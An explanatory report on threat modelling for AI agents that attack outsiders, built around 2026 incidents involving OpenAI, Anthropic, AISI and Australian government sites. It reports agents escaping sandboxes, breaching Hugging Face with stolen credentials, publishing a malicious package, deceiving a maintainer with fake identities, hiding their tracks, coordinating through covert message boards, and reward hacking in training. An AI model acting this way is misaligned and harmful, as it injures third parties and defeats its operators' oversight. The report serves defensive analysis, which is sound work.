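# Threat modelling for organisations whose own AI agents could attack third parties

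## What does it mean to treat your own AI agents as possible attackers?

In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

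Security teams routinely ask who might attack their AI systems. The AISI case gives any organisation that runs such systems reason to ask whom the systems might attack as well. The potential victims are different, and a control that works well against outside attackers may do nothing to stop an organisation's own systems from harming others.

### Agents, tools and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a code repository, to act over many steps without a person directing each one. The model itself only produces text. Software around it reads that text, carries out any command in it and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step. This loop can continue for hours. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in which they broke into real organisations' systems and found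 that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a longer list of an agent's parts. Besides the model and its tools, an agent has memory, outside data sources and privileges, meaning permissions to use particular systems. Some agents also start other agents to do parts of the work. Whom an agent could harm depends mostly on its tools and privileges. An agent with a browser and an email account has many more ways to hurt a stranger than one that can only read a folder of documents.

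The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, whether or not it built the model. In the July case, AISI was the operator, although Anthropic built the model, Claude Mythos 5. A third party is a person or organisation outside the operator that has not agreed to be a target of the agent's actions, such as the maintainer of the open-source project in the July case. A company that hires the operator to test its defences has agreed, so it is not a third party within the terms of that test.

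Scope means the targets, actions and networks that the operator has authorised for a task. An unsanctioned action is one outside that scope that nobody asked for or approved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of the 43 runs that AISI gave it. Operators rarely write down the whole scope. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA allow for unwritten limits in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), under which an agent can breach "explicit or implicit" limits on its task. This is sensible because no operator could list every stranger whom an agent should not deceive, but people could still disagree about marginal cases.

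A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what code or an agent inside it can reach. It can block access to some systems while leaving others reachable. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines that cut them off from the rest of its infrastructure, but deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. No agent tried to break out. The sandbox protected AISI as designed, and the attack on the open-source project went through the internet access that AISI had allowed.

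### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what could be harmed, by whom, by what route, and which controls guard against it. One of ASD's scenarios shows how these parts usually relate. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can approve purchases and deal with suppliers. A malicious actor compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

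Here the organisation needs to protect its own money and contracts. The adversary is the malicious actor, who attacks through the outside tool and then uses the agent's excessive privileges to cause fraudulent payments. The trust boundary, the line where data or commands pass from something the organisation does not trust to something it does, runs between the tool and the agent. Narrower privileges, vetting of outside tools and stronger identity checks would help.

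Now suppose that nobody has compromised the procurement agent. A manager asks it to find out, by the end of the day, what a competitor pays a particular supplier. The figures are behind the supplier's customer login, which the agent bypasses. The organisation's own money, tools and network are unharmed, and every control in the previous paragraph could be working. The agent has instead harmed the supplier and the competitor, neither of which appears in the original threat model.

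| Part of the threat model | Usual assessment | Agent as adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting | The operator's data, money and systems | Third parties' data, money and systems |
| Adversary | An outsider or a malicious insider | The operator's own agent |
| Trust boundary | Between the outside world and the agent | Between the agent and everything it can reach |
| Route | Into the operator's network, often through the agent | Out of it, through the agent's ordinary tools |
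| Impact | The operator suffers a loss | A stranger suffers a loss, and the operator may have to answer for it |
| Typical control | Filter what comes in and guard secrets | Limit and watch what goes out |

The left-hand column describes inward risk and the right-hand column outward risk. NIST, the US standards agency, draws nearly the same contrast in a footnote written with NSA and CISA. A "control incident", as they define it, occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies classify an event as a control incident because of where it came from, namely an AI system, and as a cybersecurity incident because of what it hit, such as a computer system or data. One event can be both, when an agent oversteps at one organisation and breaks into another. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include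 unauthorised payments, contact with outsiders and movement of physical machinery.

Outward risk is also harder to notice. An operator may notice when it loses its own money or data, but when a third party bears the loss, the operator may see only an agent that finished its task. The operator also can't count on the victim to complain. When Anthropic announced its first three incidents in July 2026, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

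### Three ways an agent can come to attack

An operator's agent may overstep while pursuing its assigned task, an outsider may hijack it, or an insider or customer may misuse it.

The AISI agent overstepped when it attacked the open-source project to solve the exercise it had been set. Agents can also overstep outside hacking tests. ASD (2026) relays an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved the method, and the agent could not undo what it had done. The harm was small, but the customer who lost their place had no part in the arrangement between the user and the assistant, like the project's maintainer in the AISI case.

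Attackers hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent will read. ASD gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The operator is the victim in that example, but the same technique could just as easily turn the agent against third parties, for instance by making it send fraudulent messages from an address that the operator's customers trust.

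In misuse, a person with ordinary access to the agent gives it the harmful instruction. In another of ASD's scenarios, an insider tells a software-updating agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A customer of a company that rents out agents might also tell one to attack a competitor.

Hijacking and misuse both involve a person who wants to cause harm, and both depend on a hostile instruction that a filter or an access check might catch. An overstepping agent has received no hostile instruction. Its operator gave it a legitimate task, and the problem is how it carried out that task. The US agencies make the same distinction and call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it, so they do not treat a prompt injection as the primary cause of a control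 incident.

Overstepping is the main concern here, because defences against hostile people do not cover it. In practice, though, many of the controls overlap. A rule that stops an agent from connecting to a stranger's server works the same way whether the attempt originated with a criminal, a customer or the model itself. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took this approach in interim advice of August 2026, which followed several incidents of unsanctioned activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre recommended sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access to limit "unintended or malicious activity".

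The categories can also overlap. The agent in AISI's test tried to leave harmful instructions in places where it expected other organisations' AI tools to read and follow them. If that had worked, one operator's overstepping agent would have carried out a prompt injection attack on another operator.

### What the word "attacker" implies

Calling an agent an attacker describes what it does, without implying that it is malicious or conscious. A threat model depends on which systems an adversary can reach and what it can do to them.

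This is convenient, because the evidence about the models' intentions is unclear, and Anthropic has already revised its interpretation once. In July 2026 it wrote that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that its models had mostly mistaken the real systems they attacked for parts of a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic partly withdrew this account. It now found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said they were. The investigators still saw no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

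In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model through simulated replications of the original test in the AISI case. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It is hard to say what intention, if any, fits that pattern. The maintainer would have received the same malicious code whatever the model intended, and AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

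Security engineers developed the idea of an adversary for opponents that search and adapt. An AI agent can do both without malice, and in this respect it is more like such an opponent than a faulty machine. AISI's agent worked around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and when someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. NIST, NSA and CISA accordingly tell operators to build controls on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A safety engineer might still object that an adversary without malice is just a hazard. The objection has some merit, and ASD recommends a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, as well as threat modelling.

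An operator can treat its agents as possible attackers without expecting any given agent to attack, just as companies limit what their employees can access without suspecting each of them of theft. In AISI's exercise, which covered seven models, 112 of the 122 runs contained no identified action outside the test's scope.

### Why a sandbox with no secrets can still be high-risk

Inward and outward assessments differ most for sandboxes that contain nothing of value. Anthropic's incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tests in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The companies were fictional, and the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. The usual, inward assessment would rate this setup as very safe, because an intruder would find only a fictional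 company's records.

The risk to outsiders depends on what the agent can do and what it can reach. The same environment held a capable model with instructions to break into something. Anthropic had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, the filters and monitoring that developers add to released models to block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the model could do without them. The environment also had a live internet connection, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about. The lack of secrets in the environment did not protect outsiders, because the models got into real organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and needed none of Anthropic's credentials.

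On 30 July 2026, Anthropic acknowledged this problem in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It wrote that a test environment with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", but that "we need to change how we model such threats" because advanced agents are a substantial threat on their own, even without access to sensitive information.

An agent in an empty sandbox can hurt no one if the sandbox really is sealed, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred had the isolation worked as intended. But an operator can be wrong about whether a sandbox is sealed. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. This was already false in January 2026, when the earliest incident occurred, and no one checked for about six months. OpenAI had also isolated a test environment, and its models got out that July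 through a previously unknown software flaw. An operator that ranks its sandboxes by the sensitivity of their contents will put environments like these at the bottom of the list and will probably test their isolation last.

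## What happened when organisations' agents attacked outsiders in 2026?

Four cases became public between July and September 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations over an internet connection that nobody at Anthropic knew about. AISI's agents targeted real people over a connection that AISI had deliberately given them. In the last case to emerge, OpenAI's models entered parts of Australian government websites that were closed to them. All four cases happened while the operators were training or testing models, not during work for a customer.

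Most of the available accounts come from the operators, who have an interest in how their own incidents look. The Hugging Face case is the best documented, because outside researchers also read the agents' transcripts.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to build a working attack on it, proving success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

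According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test in isolated containers with no direct internet access and with its cyber safeguards switched off. Because agents often need to install software, the containers could still reach a package service inside OpenAI's research network that fetched software from the internet. A service like this can become an indirect path, a route to the outside that stays open when an operator blocks direct access. Two models took part. An experimental research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with its safeguards on.

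On 8 July, agents began to exploit a previously unknown flaw in the package service and reached the internet. They also found that the service let them leave notes for one another, and turned it into a message board. Some guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working login credentials for Hugging Face users' accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the others.

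The break-in at Hugging Face began the next day. Agents uploaded malicious datasets that made the company's servers expose internal files, including credentials for the live systems that serve its users. By that afternoon the agents were running their own commands on those systems. They went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the live processes that handle users' datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the code, but the change never reached the live product.

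Agents also took data from Hugging Face's users. One took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Others shared stolen material through public Hugging Face pages. One of these encrypted a private archive before sharing it, but another copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. In test runs on 19 July, agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's products and its customers' data were not harmed.

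Agents also used the accounts or servers of several other outsiders that had no other connection to the test. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put an application online without requiring a login. Agents took control of it on 9 July and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", so the victim was the customer. On another service, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1, agents used one customer's leaked credentials to store attack files and more stolen credentials between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence of damage there beyond the use of that account. The agents also relayed some of their traffic through free public web services, whose owners did not know what the traffic was.

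Agents had already used exposed credentials in May, two months before the July break-in. On 13 May, during a training run, an agent could not find a protein database file it needed, so it used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for it. This incident matters because the agent's goal had nothing to do with hacking. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed credentials and used them to create a repository and set up a small relay for web traffic on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between the 26 May activity and the July break-in.

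### How the agents reasoned about Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. While about 700 of the agents on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face, the rate was higher among the 533 that METR counts as active there when the attack got under way, more than 90% of which joined in.

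The agents did not think that Hugging Face was part of the exercise. METR checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended, and that none decided the attack was a legitimate part of the task. One agent noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another accepted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its scope but carried on, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it".

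A few agents held back. One looked at another agent's uploads to Hugging Face, judged them malicious and decided to stay away. A second had obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It decided not to use that power because of the "huge ethical risks", in METR's paraphrase, but kept investigating with other credentials it had no right to use.

In one case of restraint, an agent that had found email credentials on the hijacked Modal application asked on the message board whether it should email a real researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access, and the first agent complied. Judging by its handle, the agent that objected had also found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to use a malicious dataset against the company. It was apparently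 willing to break into a company's servers but not to deceive a person.

No agent told a human, and METR found only three to six transcripts, out of about 1,300 it searched, in which an agent considered doing so. One of these agents noticed exposed credentials but reasoned that reporting them was not its task. Others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and did not look for one.

These findings call for some caution. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR worries that this made the reviewed agents' reasoning look better than it was. The searches may also have missed some refusals, although they would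 have to have missed a great many to change the overall findings. OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

### Anthropic's agents and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, one of which was broken into in four of them. Anthropic dated the earliest incident to April 2026.

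These were the capture-the-flag exercises already described. Cyber safeguards were off, but the models still had their normal safety training. The models also had live internet access, although their prompts stated that they did not. Irregular, an Anthropic evaluation partner, supplied the test environments. The prompts did not specify where the models could or couldn't look for the flag, so no written rule put a real company's server out of bounds.

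The incident that Anthropic considers the most serious began when Irregular invented a company whose name happened to match a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

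Claude Mythos 5 caused damage without choosing a victim. During the test, it found a fictional company's instructions for new developers, which mentioned a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it, and published it on PyPI, the real public registry that programmers worldwide use to install Python software.

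To open an account there, the model needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. It looked for a free phone service but found none, then tried several ways of raising money for a number, which also failed. Eventually it found an email provider that would accept it. Anthropic remarks that a human participant who had to go to these lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. The model had considered that possibility early on, and reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

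The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package's hidden code sent that company's credentials to a collection point Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic counts the security company, which Claude had not known existed, as the victim.

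In the remaining incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target and looked for alternatives. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet for openings and broke into one company's web application with well-known techniques. For most of the run, the model assumed that everything it touched was simulated. It stopped after it noticed that the machine it had compromised was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise and concluded that the target was real.

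Anthropic's figure of three organisations counts only those whose systems the models entered. It leaves out the owners of the other systems that ran the package and of the thousands of targets that the research model scanned. Most of these owners probably suffered nothing worse than a few unwanted connections or a quick clean-up, but none had agreed to take part.

### AISI's agents and an open-source project

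AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break through to reach a protected piece of data. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with open internet access and the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and the other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

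That agent targeted the open-source project, which was on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one maintainer into accepting its code. After somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent considered adopting a new identity and carrying on. It also sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service to get them, or the AI coding tools they used, to run the harmful code. AISI had never before seen an agent try social engineering on real people.

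Agents in different runs also worked together, although AISI was assessing them independently. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with any other agent attempting the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. They cooperated through a public website, without the shared internal service that OpenAI's agents had needed.

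AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some of the actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service and helped AISI remove what they had left. But AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

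### OpenAI's agents and Australian government websites

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a government health statistics service. The Jakarta Post's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) reports that he said the agent had accessed public and non-public files. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) quotes the word "infiltrated". Neither description makes clear whether the agent belonged to a customer or was part of a test.

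OpenAI answered that question a few days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which apologises and says the company's models accessed the websites in June "during internal training and evaluation". So this was not ordinary use of a product, but it may not have been a hacking test either. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. Novaknown is a small technology site, so this detail needs a stronger source. If it is correct, this is the most relevant of the four cases for organisations that never run hacking tests, because this kind of research is ordinary office work.

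The conditions are less clear than in the other cases. OpenAI says that after the incident it blocked live internet access in these research environments and began serving stored copies of web pages instead (company statement, quoted in Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). This implies that the models could reach the live web in June.

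The best-documented access was to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* dates it to 18 June and describes the system involved as a research model. The portal lets the public download health statistics, but the model went beyond the public part. Smalley and Greig report that the breaches also affected the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. A fourth incident involved the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but OpenAI judged that its models' activity there "seemed consistent with public access".

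Accounts of the harm differ. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, while Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining his claim when Novaknown reported it on 24 September, and nothing in OpenAI's published account supported it. The claim matters because an intruder that can write to a government server can do much more damage than one that can only read statistics. Both sides agree that there is no evidence of access to anyone's personal Medicare or patient records. Hall, in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, writes of access to "health care records", which could easily mislead readers. The government also complained that OpenAI did not notify it until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

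### Further disclosures in September

OpenAI found the Australian breaches while checking whether its training and testing had affected anyone besides Hugging Face. The same summer, according to Smalley and Greig, its agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. The agents also copied data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. That data was already public, but the people training the models had not authorised the copying.

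Agents had also been using strangers' websites to talk to one another. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, describes how OpenAI's agents used a German wiki this way. She also relays a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that they had used at least ten more sites. Many of these were wikis, and one was a university's link shortener. The agents left messages in places open to anyone, without hacking the sites, and Reuters likened this to spam. Clearing up such messages is a nuisance for site owners, and a list of possible victims that included only hacked organisations would leave these owners out.

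Anthropic's total also rose, from three incidents to four. Its longer investigation, described in the previous section, dated the earliest to January instead of April.

### What differed between the cases

The agents reached the outside world by different routes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had isolated its hacking test, but the agents got out by attacking a package service they were allowed to use. Anthropic believed its tests were isolated, but its models could already reach the internet. AISI gave its agents a connection deliberately. OpenAI's research models in the Australian case also seem to have had live web access from the start. A more secure package service would have helped only in the Hugging Face case, and checking for a working internet connection would have helped only in Anthropic's. AISI already knew about its connection and needed to reconsider whether the agents should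 have it.

Anthropic used this difference to defend itself. In July it argued that its incidents were closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. This argument is a fair account of how the models got online, but it is less convincing about what they did next. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs after recognising that its target was real, much as OpenAI's agents carried on after recognising that Hugging Face was out of scope. Anthropic has since moved closer to this view.

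The figures from Anthropic and AISI don't allow a comparison of how often the agents attacked. Anthropic reported six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI reported ten in 122, or about one in 12. Anthropic counted runs that ended with a model inside a real organisation's systems, whereas AISI counted every action outside the scope of the test, including failed attempts. By Anthropic's measure, AISI's count might well be zero. Every AISI agent also had open internet access, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs include any in which a model could have obtained it. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often an agent used by another organisation would attack somebody.

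The harm seems to have depended at least as much on the victims' defences as on the agents' skill. Anthropic's models got production data with basic techniques. The AISI agent attempted a much more elaborate deception and got nothing, because a maintainer read the code carefully. OpenAI's agents found new software flaws but also relied on credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public. An operator cannot control the defences of the third parties its agent encounters, or know in advance how good they will be.

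| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | July 2026 | April to July 2026, with a further case from January | 25 to 28 July 2026 | June 2026 |
| Task | Hacking test | Hacking tests | Hacking test | Internal training and evaluation, reportedly research on healthcare costs |
| Route to outsiders | Broken sandbox, through a shared package service | Connection left open by mistake | Internet access granted on purpose | Apparently live web access |
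| Cyber safeguards | Off | Off | Off | Not established |
| Scale | About 700 agents in the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs, in the July review | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Three bodies affected, and a fourth where access seemed public |
| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face and its users, a Modal customer, an Organization 1 customer | Three organisations, systems that ran the package, about 9,000 scanned targets | Open-source maintainers, other people the agent contacted, GitHub | Medicare statistics service, a state crime statistics bureau, a state health department |
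| Known harm | Code run on 41 production workers, four private repositories downloaded, credentials and private data taken | Several hundred database rows accessed, credentials taken, malicious package run on 15 systems | No real-world harm found; attempted deception of real people | Non-public statistics and file names seen; claim of files written to a server disputed |

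## Why do agents attack people nobody told them to attack, and do instructions stop them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all traced the attacks to the agents' efforts to finish their assigned tasks. This can't be the full explanation, because thousands of agents with the same tools and the same kind of task attacked nobody. The investigators looked for what else had gone wrong and found tasks with no legitimate solution, bad habits from training, and agents' false beliefs about their setting. Each may need a different remedy, and an operator that rents its models can apply only some of them.

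### Tasks with no legitimate solution

ExploitGym, the hacking test in the Hugging Face case, has 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

This doesn't prove that impossibility alone caused the agents to go out of bounds. The test's creators warned that some tasks might be impossible, but nobody has shown that all 198 are. Agents also work longer on tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI's models rarely gave up. An agent that has spent hours on a problem has usually exhausted the intended methods and still has time to try others.

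Broken tasks had the same effect even when they had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After long reasoning, the agent attacked the package service to try to get online, but failed. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. Notes like this grew into an early version of the message board.

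AISI's evidence is more mixed. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. Broken tasks like these seem to make attacks more likely, but in some other runs agents attacked outsiders even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

The obvious remedy is to check that a task can be solved before giving it to an agent. Anthropic asks outside testers of its unreleased models to do this before every hacking evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), and AISI is adding similar checks. This is fairly easy for a practice network with a known answer, but harder across a whole training programme. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and scale make it difficult to be sure that agents can solve every training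 problem as intended.

Office tasks rarely have a known correct answer, but a company can still check beforehand that the links open, the logins work, and the agent has permission to read the files it needs. It can also give the agent an acceptable way to fail. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after trying to abort its task and finding no way to do so. METR likewise found OpenAI agents that saw no obvious way to contact a human. An instruction such as "if you cannot finish, stop and report why" is easy to add, although nobody has yet published a test of how much it helps.

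### Habits from training

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Training then reinforces that behaviour too.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had been rewarding agents for breaking into systems when the proper tool was missing. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It used a flaw in the setup to reach the hidden original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular time attached, on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, took control of the machine and changed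 the time directly. Neither agent harmed a third party, but both got positive scores.

OpenAI measured out-of-bounds probing and unauthorised communication between agents over part of one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The rate of probing rose. Unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the package service contained an accidental message board and offered a way onto the internet. The agents that built a new board in July may have been repeating something that had worked before.

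OpenAI ran agents at several levels of reasoning effort, some far beyond what its products allow, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent because long tasks require it. It also admits that users sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut, so trainers can't simply penalise every departure from the expected method.

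These records can't establish that reward hacking causes attacks, because many things about a model change during training. To test whether it does, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments. Models had cheated in some of these during actual training runs, and Anthropic's reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest.

Anthropic then placed the trained model in simulated incidents that drew on the AISI and Hugging Face cases. Another language model made up the result of every action, so none of the actions could reach a real system. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated internal and third-party systems. In other tests, it tampered with the program that scored it, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making bioweapons, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could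 cheat.

Anthropic also ran the same hacking simulations on an earlier version of the model, from before the extra training, and on several of its publicly available models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The earlier version is the more informative comparison because it differs only in lacking the extra training, so the result is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating on tasks can make it willing to attack outsiders.

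The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents. All 80 of its environments were flawed, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of its production environments when it paused changes to them for about a month in April. Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives no attack rates, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that its own clean-up probably prevented worse incidents. It does say that cheating in training is not the only cause.

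Investigators later looked for the origin of the biased reasoning that had accompanied the attacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they found examples of it in training records, but that it did not become more common as training went on and they could not identify a root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they had no access to the training data. The evidence that training taught the models to break rules is currently stronger than the evidence that it taught them to reason in this biased way.

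Only developers can apply the main remedy, which is to repair or remove training tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic rolled back three days of training on one model in February after it saw signs of reward hacking, but its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. An operator that rents a model can test several on its own tasks and choose between them, but it has to accept the habits of the one it chooses.

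### False beliefs about the setting

Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access. Three of them came across plenty of evidence that their targets were real, and each responded differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 accepted that it was attacking a real company but wrongly believed it had permission. It assumed the company was in scope because it could reach the company's website from the exercise and the names matched. OpenAI's models behaved similarly in another test by Irregular, which built Anthropic's exercises. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic later re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went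 ahead far less often.

The internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped attacking. In July, Anthropic cited this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. Later re-runs from the same part of the transcript undermined that reading. The model carried on attacking in more than half of them, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

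Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious software package, never tested its surroundings systematically. To find out whether it could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic showed each result from the run, without the surrounding history, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly concluded this about only three results, or about 1% of the total. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not considered the question for the rest.

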